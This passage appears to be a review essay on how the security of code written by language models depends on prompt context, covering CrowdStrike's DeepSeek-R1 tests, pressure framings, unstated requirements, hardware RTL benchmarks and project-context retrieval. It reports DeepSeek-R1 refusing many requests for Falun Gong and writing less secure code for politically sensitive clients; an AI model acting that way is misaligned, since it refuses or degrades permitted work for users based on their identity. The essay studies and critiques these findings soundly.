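CrowdStrike gives no separate rates for these clients. One possible figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*, which relays a September 2025 Washington Post report on the same research. According to this account, 22.8% of the code for an industrial control system had flaws, rising to 42.1% when the request came from an Islamic State project. Neither number appears in the publication CrowdStrike released two months later.

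If the 22.8% is comparable with the later figures, the 8.2-point rise has two steps. Naming an industrial control system raised the rate by 3.8 points, from 19% to 22.8%, and placing it in Tibet raised it by another 4.4. Almost half of the effect that CrowdStrike attributes to politics would then come from the control system. The first step would also be the opposite of what we would expect from a model that takes more care when more is at stake.

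This evidence is thin. Fifty tasks with five runs each give 250 answers per wording, so 3.8 points is a difference of nine or ten answers, which chance could easily produce. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives the figure of about 23% for "standard responses", so that figure may not describe control systems alone.

### Doubts about the DeepSeek result

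In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, a newsletter column in Lawfare, Uren (2025) calls the result "genuinely concerning" but suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking cases. The 27.2% rate is for one very specific client. CrowdStrike does not give the rates for Taiwan, for Hong Kong, or for Tibet without the control system, and Uren assumes they were lower.

The arithmetic supports his suspicion. Of 250 answers, 27.2% is exactly 68, and 19% is 47 or 48. If the wording had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one of every 30 comparisons. CrowdStrike had 120 altered wordings to compare with the plain one, so a few such differences would be unsurprising even in an unbiased model. CrowdStrike also reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. These would be firmer evidence if each combines answers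 from many wordings, but CrowdStrike does not describe the statistical test or give the rates.

The grading adds some uncertainty. One person at CrowdStrike graded 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale as the judging model. Measured against that person's grades, the model was right about whether an answer was vulnerable in 91% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that were correct with the share of vulnerable answers that it caught, was 0.89. Errors that were equally common under every wording would make a real difference between wordings look smaller. But if the judge saw the system prompt, its errors could create a false difference, because a language model might grade code for a bank, or for Islamic State, more strictly than the same code with no organization named. CrowdStrike does not say whether it hid the prompt from the judge.

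A follow-up test comes closer to comparing high stakes with low. CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete website for Uyghurs, with a sign-up form, stored passwords and an admin panel. The site worked, but it had no authentication, so anyone could open the admin panel and see users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every version had severe vulnerabilities, with 35% storing passwords with weak scrambling or none. The model's websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

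A leaked membership list could put Uyghurs in far more danger than football fans, so DeepSeek-R1's code was less secure where a leak could do more harm. The model did respond to the client's identity. It refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, and its reasoning for one request, which CrowdStrike quotes, describes the group as "a sensitive group" and discusses whether helping would break a policy. It seems to have treated the client's identity as a political matter rather than a reason to protect the users. But CrowdStrike had filled the Uyghur prompt with phrases it already knew caused trouble, and it doesn't report how many times it repeated the test or any rates for the fan club.

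CrowdStrike suggests that training DeepSeek-R1 to respect Chinese political rules led it to associate certain names with something bad, and that this association made its code worse. Tom's Hardware lists other possible explanations, including deliberate sabotage and a shortage of training material from places like Tibet. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to write insecure code, and says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

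Uren and Tom's Hardware both retell CrowdStrike's own tests, and neither mentions an independent replication. CrowdStrike says a smaller version of R1 behaved in much the same way, often with stronger effects. But the same team tested it with the same method, and DeepSeek trained it on the larger model's answers. CrowdStrike also tested Western models but published their flaw rates only for the plain prompt, not the altered ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models would also write worse code for a Tibetan control system.

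Despite these doubts, a phrase in the system prompt that is irrelevant to how a function should be written can probably change how secure the function is, at least in one model from January 2025. A model's caution can therefore vary with the client for reasons unrelated to the harm a failure would cause.

### Threats and appeals to importance

Tone may have a similar effect. In *Do Influence Tactics Matter?*, Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote short passages to place before a coding task, based on seven tactics people use to influence one another at work, such as flattery, offering something in return and applying pressure. A second version of the pressure passage and a neutral request for comparison brought the total to nine framings. The researchers tested five open models: three from Meta's Llama family, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and Qwen 3.

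The first set of tasks was LiveCodeBench, a collection of 1,055 competition-style programming puzzles. In the pressure framing, the user tells the model that it must complete the task, that the user will be watching, and that "there will be some very negative consequences for you" if the work falls short. Bandit, a static analyser for Python, gave significantly more low-severity security warnings for this code than for code written after the neutral request. The second version of the pressure passage had the same effect, and both versions also led to fewer correct solutions.

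The effect on warnings was small. Framing accounted for about 2% of the variation left after the statistical model accounted for the other factors, and the largest difference between any two framings was about 0.3 standard deviations. A minor warning in a solution to a competition puzzle would also rarely matter, because these puzzles have no users, stored data or trust boundary. Deaconu and colleagues suggest that commanding language tends to accompany hasty, compressed answers in the text that models learn from.

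In this framing, the bad consequences fall on the model, and the user doesn't say who would suffer if the software failed. That makes it pressure rather than a description of the stakes, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve bad consequences. Like DeepSeek's result, this is an example of caution that shifts with something other than the stakes. A worried developer trying to communicate the stakes could easily write a threat instead of the necessary description of the data and its users.

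The second set of tasks, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real bug reports from open-source projects. Deaconu and colleagues used 485 of them, and two of their framings for these tasks mention importance. One calls the task "critical for ensuring system stability and functionality", and the other says that thousands of people rely on the software every day. Neither these nor any other framing, including pressure, had a significant effect on the number of security warnings.

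The result is weak evidence that models disregard the stakes, because the test gave them little chance to respond. A bug fix usually changes a few lines of an existing program, which leaves little room for new safeguards. The framings did not mention attackers, private data or any particular harm. Deaconu and colleagues also counted warnings only in patches that passed the project's tests. A patch that added an access check without introducing a weakness would have scored the same as one that added nothing.

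An older study, *Ocassionally Secure* (Elgedawy, Dosch and colleagues, 2024), compared code from several assistants when the user did or did not express concern about security. GPT-4's code was no more secure for the security-conscious user, although only that user received explanatory notes with it. For Google's Bard, the user's attitude made no difference. Both systems are long out of date. Also, a user who says that security matters gives the model information it would otherwise have to infer.

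### The missing comparison

CrowdStrike may already have the data for a better test. Its list contains 13 named organisations, 12 general settings (including "no setting") and nine places or groups (including "no place or group"). Pairing every setting with every place or group gives 108 wordings, and adding the 13 organisations gives 121, the number CrowdStrike reports. It therefore probably ran "for a financial institution" and "for a healthcare provider" without any political addition, on the same 50 tasks as the plain prompt. Publishing the rates for these prompts would give a first answer about DeepSeek-R1.

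With 250 answers per wording, the difference between naming a bank and using the plain prompt would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. Combining the six high-stakes clients would give 1,500 answers to compare with the plain prompt's 250, but would reduce the margin only to about 5 points. If naming a bank cut the rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 14%, a useful improvement, an experimenter would need roughly 860 answers per wording to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. That would mean running each of the 50 tasks about 17 times instead of five.

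The list also lacks a client for whom a failure would hardly matter. The plain prompt doesn't specify a client, and a model might reasonably write its code for an ordinary business. If its code for a bank were no safer than its code for an unspecified client, the mention of a bank might have no effect, or the model might write code for every client as carefully as for a bank. Adding "for one person's recipe collection" would help distinguish these possibilities.

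Scoring is harder, because the share of vulnerable answers mostly reflects baseline safeguards. To measure safeguards beyond the baseline, including needless ones, the experimenter would have to decide in advance which safeguards each client needs for each task, then check the code for each one. This would exclude many short tasks. A function that sorts a list of names needs no extra safeguards for a bank, so its code should stay the same whatever the system prompt says about the client.

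## Requests that leave the security requirements unsaid

The prompts in CrowdStrike's experiment at least named a client. Many requests for code don't say who will use it, where it will run or what it has to withstand. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, tested eight models from 2025 on requests with gaps or risks of three kinds:

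- Vague requirements. The user asks for a feature and sets no security requirements. "Implement a login API" leaves open how to protect passwords and how sessions should work.
- Missing deployment details. The user doesn't describe the setting in which the software will run, as in "implement a file upload service".
- A conflict with security. The user asks for something unsafe, often for convenience or speed, such as a program that skips certificate validation, the check that it has reached the right server.

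*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), an interview study, found that engineers who could name common vulnerabilities and describe good authorisation practice still left security out of their first prompts, expecting to deal with it in review.

### A file upload service with no setting

The request for a file upload service doesn't specify whether the service faces the public, runs inside a company or is open only to trusted users, but the code's security needs depend on this. On the open internet, a stranger could upload a program disguised as a picture. If the server runs code from the folder where it keeps uploads, the stranger could then start the program by visiting the file's address. Another visitor could fill the disk with huge files. A public service therefore needs limits on the type, size and number of files, and perhaps a malware scan. A service that three colleagues use to share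 scanned receipts on an office network could do without most of these measures.

Both versions of the code should never use a user's file name in the storage path, because a name like `../../app/settings.py` leads out of the upload folder and could overwrite part of the program. This attack is called path traversal. Preventing it is a baseline safeguard because the program can generate its own file name in one line of code.

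A model that gets this request could ask where the service will run, state an assumption, or, to be safe, write the code as if the service will be on the public internet. Ma and colleagues grade only the code, so a model gets no credit for asking a good question.

The researchers wrote 50 pairs of prompts for each of the three situations in each of nine programming languages, for a total of 1,350 pairs. One prompt in each pair contains the gap or the conflict, and the other adds security guidance. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every prompt five times. Experts judged each answer vulnerable or secure, with help from static analysers and GPT-5.

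Without the guidance, every model wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time. The rate was 66% for vague requests and 52% for requests with conflicting requirements. Ma and colleagues suggest that an explicit trade-off makes models more cautious. A user who asks to skip certificate validation has mentioned the safeguard, while a user who asks for a login page hasn't mentioned any.

The guidance lowered the vulnerability rate by between 37% (Qwen3-4B, a small model) and 45% (Claude Sonnet 4). It helped least with conflicts, where up to 19% of answers went from secure to vulnerable. The net gain (the share of answers that improved minus the share that got worse) fell to 12 percentage points.

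Ma and colleagues take the 19% as a sign that security guidance is fragile when it conflicts with what the user wants, but chance could explain much of it. The net gain always equals the drop in the vulnerability rate, so a gain of 12 points would take the rate for conflicts from 52% to 40%. If the two answers in each pair were independent, with 48% of first answers secure and 40% of second answers vulnerable, the share of pairs that got worse would be 0.48 × 0.40, or 19%. The real share due to chance is probably lower, because some tasks are easier than others under both prompts, and the published figures may come from the worst case rather than the average. Still, a secure answer followed by a vulnerable one doesn't show that the guidance caused the vulnerability.

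The missing deployment details are the part of the benchmark most relevant to context blindness, but the design doesn't isolate their effect, because the fuller prompts both describe the setting and add security constraints. A model that improved may have responded only to the constraints rather than to the fact that the service was public. The experts also had to decide whether an upload service with no stated setting was vulnerable, which they could hardly do without assuming one.

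The poster prints only one pair of prompts. The supposedly vague one, for a user-management feature in an online retailer's internal system, already asks the model to "ensure that the code is secure", and the other adds a list of common Python risks. If other prompts follow this pattern, the 66% partly reflects models that ignored or misapplied a general request for security. The short conference poster doesn't give enough detail to tell whether they do.

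Andročec (2026), in *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, ran a cleaner comparison on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. The model built six web applications, including a file upload service, a task manager and a shop. It built each one twice, once from a description that never mentioned security and once from the same description with a list of security requirements at the end. Andročec tested the results with scanners and by hand, and confirmed 51 flaws in the versions built without the requirements and 24 in the versions built with them. All 13 critical or high-severity flaws were in the versions built without the requirements.

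Several of the plain applications lacked baseline safeguards. Three of the six stored passwords as readable text. The plain upload service let users write files outside the intended folder. The plain task manager signed its login tokens with a secret written into the source code, so anyone who saw the code could log in as any user. Opus 4.8 could evidently write the safeguards, because it scrambled passwords and kept secrets out of the code when this was required.

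The list of requirements was the same for all six applications, and Andročec says it didn't hint at each one's likely weaknesses. But it told the model to restrict uploads by type, size and destination, which are roughly the protections an upload service needs. The model only had to follow instructions, not judge what the application needed. Andročec also ran each version only once and was the only person to rate the flaws, so makes no claim about cause. All six pairs still favoured the longer prompt, which would happen about once in 64 times if the list made no difference and ties were impossible.

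### Secrets left behind in a chip

The owner of a web application can add a missing safeguard in an update, but the maker of a chip usually can't, because nobody can patch the circuit after the chip is made. Hardware designers write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between registers, the chip's small internal stores, at each tick of its clock. Design tools then turn this code into a circuit.

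Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, studied what happens when a model writes RTL code from a description that covers only what the design should do. They define an implicit security obligation as something a safe implementation must do although the written specification doesn't entail it. In symbols, if *O*(*w*) is the set of obligations that a design must meet to be free of weakness *w*, then a specification *s* is incomplete when:

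there is an obligation *o* in *O*(*w*) that does not follow from *s*

Take a circuit that encrypts messages. It loads a key and a message into registers, produces the encrypted text and signals that it has finished. If the key stays in its register, the next program to use the circuit may be able to read it. The catalogue number for this weakness is CWE-226, and avoiding it involves three obligations:

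- The circuit must overwrite every register that held a secret before it signals that it has finished.
- It must do the same after an error or a cancelled operation.
- It must not show leftover values on its outputs before the next operation begins.

The circuit can produce correct encrypted text without meeting these obligations, so ordinary functional tests won't reveal a failure to meet them. A specification can state an obligation without using the word "security". For example, "The buffer must read as zero after completion" makes the first one explicit.

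Yang and colleagues argue that real projects often record security requirements separately from functional descriptions. Their main example is OpenTitan, an open-source chip project whose rules require designers to list security countermeasures in a configuration file. The files for 28 of its components list 283 countermeasures, and none appears only in the description of a component's function. This gives their argument limited support, because the rules require the listing and some countermeasures may also appear in the functional descriptions. Still, a model that receives only the functional description could easily miss countermeasures.

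To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called SecRTL-Gen from 98 designs in OpenTitan and three other open projects. Each design comes in four hardware languages, for a total of 392 tasks, and has separate simulation tests for function and security. All of the weaknesses concern access to resources, such as leftover secrets, overlapping memory regions and registers that the wrong program can reach. Three engineers reviewed every case. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3 and MiMo v2.5 Pro, and each did every task five times under three conditions:

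- Specification only: the model received the functional description and nothing else.
- Analysis first: the model had to write a security analysis of the description before it wrote the code.
- Weakness named: the prompt also gave the relevant CWE entry, and the model had to work out what it required of this design.

The table gives the average over the five models, with the lowest and highest model in brackets.

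| Condition | Passed functional tests | Passed security tests | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification only | 76.3% (73–79%) | 23.3% (14–35%) | 19.0% |
| Analysis first | 63.4% (61–67%) | 54.2% (48–58%) | 45.6% |
| Weakness named | 60.1% (56–64%) | 59.4% (56–64%) | 50.2% |

Asking for an analysis more than doubled the average security rate, although the models received no new facts about the design. Naming the weakness added only another five points. Both conditions also led to more code that didn't work.

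The security gain also appears among the designs that worked, so it can't be explained mainly by broken circuits, which may leak nothing because they do less. As the last column shows, 25% of working designs were also secure with the specification only (19.0 / 76.3), 72% with an analysis first and 84% with the weakness named.

### Missing skill or missing requirement

These results suggest that the models' failures come more from unstated requirements than from a lack of skill. The analysis-first condition is especially informative because the models had to identify the security requirements themselves. In many cases, they could recognise the danger and write the defence, but did so only when asked.

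About 40% of the designs still failed the security tests when the weakness was named, so Yang and colleagues overstate their results when they say these prove that awareness of weaknesses is the main bottleneck. A model may have failed to turn the general description in a CWE entry into a concrete requirement, or may have known the requirement but written the code badly. The functional losses also suggest that the models had trouble adding defences without disturbing the rest of the design.

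Yang and colleagues also turned off the models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before it answers. The analysis may have replaced some of that reasoning, so the gap between the first two conditions may be smaller in ordinary use.

*HardSecBench* (Chen, Shuai and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, separates the two kinds of failure more clearly. It tested 18 models, most of them from 2025, on 924 tasks in RTL code and firmware, the low-level software built into devices. Given only functional requirements, the models met 74% to 94% of those requirements but only 28% to 43% of the unstated security requirements. Several commercial models improved when given a general reminder about security, and improved more when the prompt named the types of vulnerability to avoid. Smaller open models barely improved with either prompt, which suggests a capability failure.

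Models that were better at programming wrote noticeably more secure code only when the request included a security hint. General skill therefore seems to help a model write a safeguard once the need for it has been indicated, but not to identify that need without a hint.

Chen and colleagues also let the models revise their code up to five times with feedback on functional errors. This raised the functional rates to between 93% and 98%, while the security rates reached only 37% to 46%. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap with MAGE, a system of cooperating agents that writes, simulates and repairs RTL code. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as its model, MAGE passed 71.9% of the functional tests and 14.0% of the security tests. Repeated revision only fixes the errors that the tests detect, and a missing security protection doesn't make a functional test fail.

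Results for software are similar, with less harm to function. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used one language model to predict from each task which weaknesses might arise, then gave official descriptions of those weaknesses to the model that wrote the code. On CWEval, a benchmark that runs the code to test it, six open models produced at least one working and secure answer in ten attempts for 49.7% of the tasks. A general instruction to write secure code raised this to 61.9%, and the predicted weaknesses raised it to 69.6%. The share of tasks with a working answer fell by only about two points.

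On another benchmark, CyberNative, smaller open models wrote safe code 91.2% of the time when the prompt named the predicted weaknesses and 44.2% of the time when it named randomly chosen ones. Both prompts mentioned security, so the difference came from whether the named weaknesses were relevant.

Newer commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, needed less help. On CyberNative they wrote safe code 21.8% of the time with no security instruction, 84.3% when asked for secure code and 95.4% when given the predicted weaknesses. The first figure exaggerates the problem, because some tasks explicitly ask for an unsafe method, such as copying text into a space too small for it. A small model trained to classify code scored the answers. It matched the benchmark's labels 95.5% of the time, but GPT-5.5 matched them only 57.5% of the time, so the small model may have learned conventions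 peculiar to these tasks. Xu and colleagues did check it against 142 human-labelled answers, and it was far more accurate than two static analysers.

The rise from 21.8% to 84.3% also conflicts with Flood's finding that "Write secure code" lowered most models' scores. The tasks and scoring differ so much that neither result reliably predicts the instruction's effect elsewhere.

None of these experiments compares high-stakes tasks with low-stakes ones. Every design in SecRTL-Gen has something to protect, so the benchmark cannot show whether the same prompts would lead a model to write code that wipes every register in a circuit that only blinks a light.

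### Working out the obligations with a program

Yang and colleagues' own remedy, RTL-Obliger, takes part of the analysis away from the language model. For the encryption circuit, it would work like this:

1. A language model reads the specification and lists the registers and other stores, along with what happens to them. It has to use a fixed set of labels. The key's register, for example, is "reusable" and "secret", and the circuit writes to it during encryption.
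2. An ordinary program compares the list with a library of patterns based on CWE entries. One pattern looks for a reusable store that receives a secret and has no step to clear it at the end. The program reports the exact registers that lack this step.
3. A language model checks each reported obligation against the specification and rejects any that don't apply. It cannot add new ones.
4. The model writes a first version of the code from the specification alone.
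5. It then revises that version to meet the remaining obligations, changing as little else as possible. If there are none, it gets a general instruction to make the code more secure.

The program in the second step always gives the same result for the same list, and a person can trace each obligation to the registers and pattern behind it. Most of the judgement happens in the first step, when the model labels a store "secret", "internal" or "public". The label identifies what needs protection, which is only a small part of assessing the stakes.

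On average across the five models, 61.6% of RTL-Obliger's designs passed both the functional and security tests, compared with 50.2% when the prompt named the weakness. Two earlier methods that supply security knowledge, SecV and RESCUE, reached 49.6% and 51.4%. RTL-Obliger passed 69.5% of the security tests and 71.9% of the functional tests, avoiding most of the functional loss that came with the other security prompts.

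Yang and colleagues tested the system with DeepSeek V4 Pro, removing one part at a time. When a language model proposed the obligations instead of the pattern-matching program, the joint pass rate fell from 57.8% to 49.7%, mostly because the code was less secure. Writing the code in one step, without a separate first version, lowered the rate to 54.8%. They had added the first version to protect function, but the one-step code did slightly better on the functional tests and worse on security. That comparison used a single run, so the difference may not be reliable.

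The comparison with other methods somewhat favours RTL-Obliger. Its patterns cover the same five families of weakness as the benchmark and would not help a designer with a different kind of problem. Yang and colleagues gave SecV and RESCUE material on the same five families, but had to rebuild both methods themselves. The benchmark also leaves out attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use or disturb its operation, which are a serious concern for chips that store keys.

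Of 9,800 attempts, 3,765 failed at least one set of tests. In 73% of these failures, the model had received obligations for the right type of weakness but still didn't produce a design that both worked and was secure. Some of these designs failed only on function, but the figure suggests that limited capability becomes a larger part of the problem once the model knows the requirements.

### Rules in the prompt but not in the request

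A model may also fail to apply a rule it has been shown. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* with 240 tasks in three regulated areas. The finance tasks are based on the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, the remote healthcare tasks on the security rule of HIPAA (the United States health-privacy law), and the connected home device tasks on EN 303 645, a European technical standard.

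For each task, the model writes a short Python program that calls tools to do what the user wants, such as creating an account or unlocking a door. The system prompt contains the tools and the text of the regulation. The user's request leaves out the safety steps. For example, a compliant program might create a user, verify the user and then grant access, but the user would write only "Create a user and grant them access".

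Song and colleagues had a language model extract rules from the regulations and express them in one of two logical forms:

- The program must not do *B* until it has done *A*. Verifying someone before granting access has this form.
- Whenever the program does *A*, it must later do *B*. A duty to log every change to a patient's record would have this form.

The researchers reviewed the rules and kept only the roughly 74% they all agreed on. A search program then built sequences of tool calls that obeyed the rules, and a language model turned each sequence into a request with the safety steps removed. A tested model passes if its program reaches the right final state and obeys every rule. Song and colleagues call the result an "unsafe success" if the program reaches the right state but breaks a rule.

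Every task comes in two versions. The workflow version lists the business steps in order, so the model only has to insert the missing safety steps. The goal version describes the desired result and leaves the planning to the model.

Song and colleagues tested 13 models, including the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families. GPT-5 did almost perfectly in finance, but on connected home devices it passed 75% of the workflow tasks and only 28% of the goal tasks. In healthcare, Gemini 2.5 Pro left out a required later step in 57% of the goal tasks, and it completed tasks unsafely much more often when it had to plan the work itself. Larger models were not always safer. GPT-5 broke fewer rules than the smaller models in its family, but Gemini 2.5 Pro often did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

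Song and colleagues attribute the difference in difficulty between the finance and home tasks to the number of safety-related tools, which was four for finance and ten for the home. The areas also differ in their rules and tasks, so the number of tools may not be the whole explanation, but it is more likely than a judgement about the stakes. GPT-5's results therefore don't show that it takes more care with money than with door locks. Some failures were also unrelated to caution, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro misusing or inventing tools in half of the finance tasks.

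The drop on the home tasks is more revealing because GPT-5 had the same regulation and tools in both versions. It could often insert the safety steps when someone else had planned the work, but it passed far less often when it also had to do the planning. The pass rate covers both function and compliance, so part of the drop may come from programs that didn't work. Still, users who describe only the goal are also the least likely to notice a missing check.

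The test checks only the order of the tool calls, not the values passed to them. A program that verified the customer and then sent the money would pass even if the user asked for a transfer far above a safe limit.

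## Safeguards already in the project that the model does not see

Models often write code for existing projects, which may already contain the rules that the request leaves out. If every page that changes a patient's record first checks for a certain permission, a new page that does so probably needs the same check. A programmer new to the project would learn this by reading the neighbouring code, but a model can do the same only if the right file is in its context.

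Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, tested how much a model's code depends on which files it sees. Their benchmark, CASE-Bench, has 145 tasks from 51 real projects, each based on a vulnerability that the project later fixed. They removed the affected code from its file and asked a model to rewrite it from a description of its function, without saying that the missing code had once contained a security flaw. They then ran functional tests on each answer, along with an exploit that succeeds against the old code and fails against the repaired code. An answer could therefore be broken, working and secure, or working but exploitable.

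The task stayed the same throughout, and only the other code in the prompt changed. Six models did every task three times under 19 conditions, which gave 49,590 answers. Thirteen of the conditions used methods for picking relevant code out of a project, eleven of them designed to make the new code work and two to make it secure. The other six were controls and reference points. Yu and colleagues had also marked the code in each project that enforces the relevant rule and any similar code that breaks it, so they could tell what each prompt contained. They distinguish four ways in which the surrounding code might affect security:

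- Exposure: the model sees the project's safeguard and can use it.
- Imitation: the model sees similar code without the safeguard and copies it.
- Dilution: the safeguard gets lost among code that has no bearing on the task.
- Priming: security-related text makes the model more careful in general, even if it contains nothing the task needs.

### A picture with no width

One example comes from libjpeg-turbo, a package for handling JPEG images. A GIF file with a width of zero made its `cjpeg` tool, which converts other formats to JPEG, divide by zero and crash. INCIBE's *CVE-2021-20205* (2021), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database of known flaws, rates the severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2021-20205*, the main threat was to availability, and the flaw was in the tool, not in the library that other programs share. The patch, as kept by the Linux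 distribution CentOS, adds only 11 lines to two files, including comments.

A model could write this safeguard without knowing anything about the project, because any program that reads a size from an untrusted file should check it before calculating with it. The project also already contained code with the check, and a method Yu and colleagues used to fetch code resembling the target happened to retrieve it.

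### Who may amend a patient's record

Similar code did not help in OpenEMR, an open-source medical records system. Until a fix in 2022, anyone with a login could change a patient's record through one of its pages. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-2732* (2022) lists the flaw's severity as 8.3 (high).

The page should have called `aclCheckCore('patients', 'amendment')`, which tests whether the user has permission to amend records. A model could not guess the permission's name from the task description. The name appears in another file, `demographics.php`, where it controls part of a different page. The code closest to the missing check is misleading, because later code in the same file checks a permission called `trans` to decide how to display the form, and the neighbouring pages that list and print amendments don't check permissions.

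| Code in the prompt, besides the target file | Secure answers out of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Similar code plus general security advice (CodeGuarder) | 1 |
| Files that Claude Code selected | 3 |
| The path from the form to the database, with the checks along it (Source-sink) | 6 |
| The safeguards and path that the researchers had marked | 12 |

No method designed to make code work produced more than three secure answers, because most of these methods favoured neighbouring pages that had no checks. With CodeGuarder's general advice, some answers required only a login, which the attacker has. Others required administrator rights, which locked out the clinician the page was meant for.

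The target file mentions patients and amendments, so the models had evidence that medical records were involved. None of the 18 answers was secure when the models were given only that file. The stakes are a reason to search for the rule or ask about it, but they don't indicate which permission to check.

### What the extra code changed

The same pattern appears across all 145 tasks. The table shows some of the 19 conditions, averaged over the six models.

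| Code in the prompt, besides the target file | Working | Working and secure | Working but exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% |
| None, with a reminder about security | 55.1% | 13.9% | 41.2% |
| Security code from another project | 56.2% | 12.9% | 43.3% |
| As much of the project as fits in 128,000 tokens | 60.9% | 12.1% | 48.8% |
| ProCC-Multi, the best method for function | 65.1% | 14.9% | 50.2% |
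| Files that Claude Code selected | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% |
| Source-sink | 61.2% | 18.1% | 43.1% |
| The marked safeguards and path | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% |

The methods designed to make code work raised the share of working answers by up to 8.2 percentage points (ProCC-Multi) and the share of secure ones by up to 3.7 points (Claude Code's selection). Exploitable code made up 72% of ProCC-Multi's gain in working code. None of the eleven methods improved security by a statistically significant amount, although the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about 5.6 points.

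Showing the model the project's safeguards had the clearest effect. With the marked safeguards in the prompt, 40% of the working code was secure (24.8 / 62.3), compared with 22% when the model saw only the target file. Yu and colleagues then removed one kind of safeguard at a time from these prompts, using three of the models. The share of secure answers fell by 8.1 points without the project's own safe functions, 6.7 without its input checks and 5.2 without its access policy. The drops were nearly the same when irrelevant code of the same length replaced the safeguards, so they came from the missing content and not from a shorter prompt. More than half of the answers that stopped being secure still worked. The rest stopped working, probably because a project's safe function also shows the model how to do the task.

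To measure imitation, the researchers inserted one real piece of insecure code from the same project into the prompt. The share of working but exploitable answers rose by 6.3 points, even though the safeguard was still there. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, found larger effects in newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They took 20 tasks from five C and C++ projects and made two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere contained the necessary check and one where it didn't. For all five agents, the share of secure answers was 25 to 49 percentage points lower in the version without the check. GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%.

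These figures are not directly comparable with the 6.3 points. Replacing secure code with insecure code removes the safeguard and also gives the model something to copy, so it combines exposure and imitation. Sun and colleagues also chose tasks that had similar code to copy from, and counted an answer as a success if the project built and the known attack failed, without running functional tests. Another of their experiments used 96 web applications, each written alongside separate programs that it didn't need. The gap between results with secure and insecure neighbours averaged 7.8 points. Flaws in the neighbours that couldn't occur in the new application made little consistent difference. The agents seem to copy particular patterns rather than become careless in general when the surrounding code is poor.

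Dilution mattered mostly in long prompts. Moving the safeguard to the middle lowered the score by 0.6 points in a prompt of 4,000 tokens (word fragments) and by 5.9 points in one of 64,000. Longer prompts also tend to include more insecure examples, an effect that is hard to separate from dilution. When one method, ReACC-Hybrid, could fetch 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000, secure answers fell from 16.6% to 14.6%, while the share of prompts with an insecure example rose from 41% to 90%. Appending up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised the share of exploitable answers by less than one point.

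Priming barely increased the share of secure answers. Security code from another project raised it by 0.3 percentage points, and a general reminder raised it by 1.3. The reminder also lowered the share of working answers, because some of the code now rejected legitimate input.

A reminder helped much more in another test. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave coding agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the share of answers that both worked and were secure by 15.6 to 21.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These agents could explore the project and test their work, whereas the models that got the reminder in CASE-Bench saw one file. A reminder may help more when a model can look for the safeguard, but this is only a guess, because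 the models and tasks also differ.

### Rules that only the project knows

Yu and colleagues sorted their tasks by how specific the necessary safeguard is to the project. The width check is general knowledge. Other safeguards use a function from the project, and the most specific ones, like OpenEMR's permission, follow a project policy. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of context added to the share of secure answers, compared with the target file alone.

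| What the safeguard depends on | Best method for function | Source-sink | Marked safeguards and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | +2.0 | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| A function in the project | +6.4 | +6.8 | +14.8 |
| A policy of the project | +0.8 | +7.4 | +17.0 |

Retrieval aimed at functionality selects code by comparing text. It sometimes finds a useful function but almost never a policy, because a permission rule in a central file looks nothing like the page it applies to. A neighbouring page that omits the rule looks very similar, so it is more likely to be retrieved. Source-sink retrieval does better because it follows the data through the program.

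Access control, or who may do what, was the hardest family. Only 2.0% of answers were secure when the model saw the target file alone, and 2.9% with the method that did best on function. Source-sink raised the share to 9.3%, and the marked safeguards raised it to 17.6%. There were only 25 such tasks, but removing the policy from the prompt caused a drop of 11.3 points on them, about twice the average for all tasks.

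Newer agents have the same weakness. Without the reminder, the six agents that Wu and colleagues tested wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1% of the tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 24.7%. The agents did best on memory errors, where 34.3% of answers were working and secure. A check on the length of a buffer belongs in the code being written, and careful programmers include it by habit. The agents almost never succeeded when they had to decide which data to withhold (0.7%) or which addresses a server should refuse to contact (2.4%), and the reminder barely helped with either. Some of these policies may be impossible to work out from the project, even after reading all of it.

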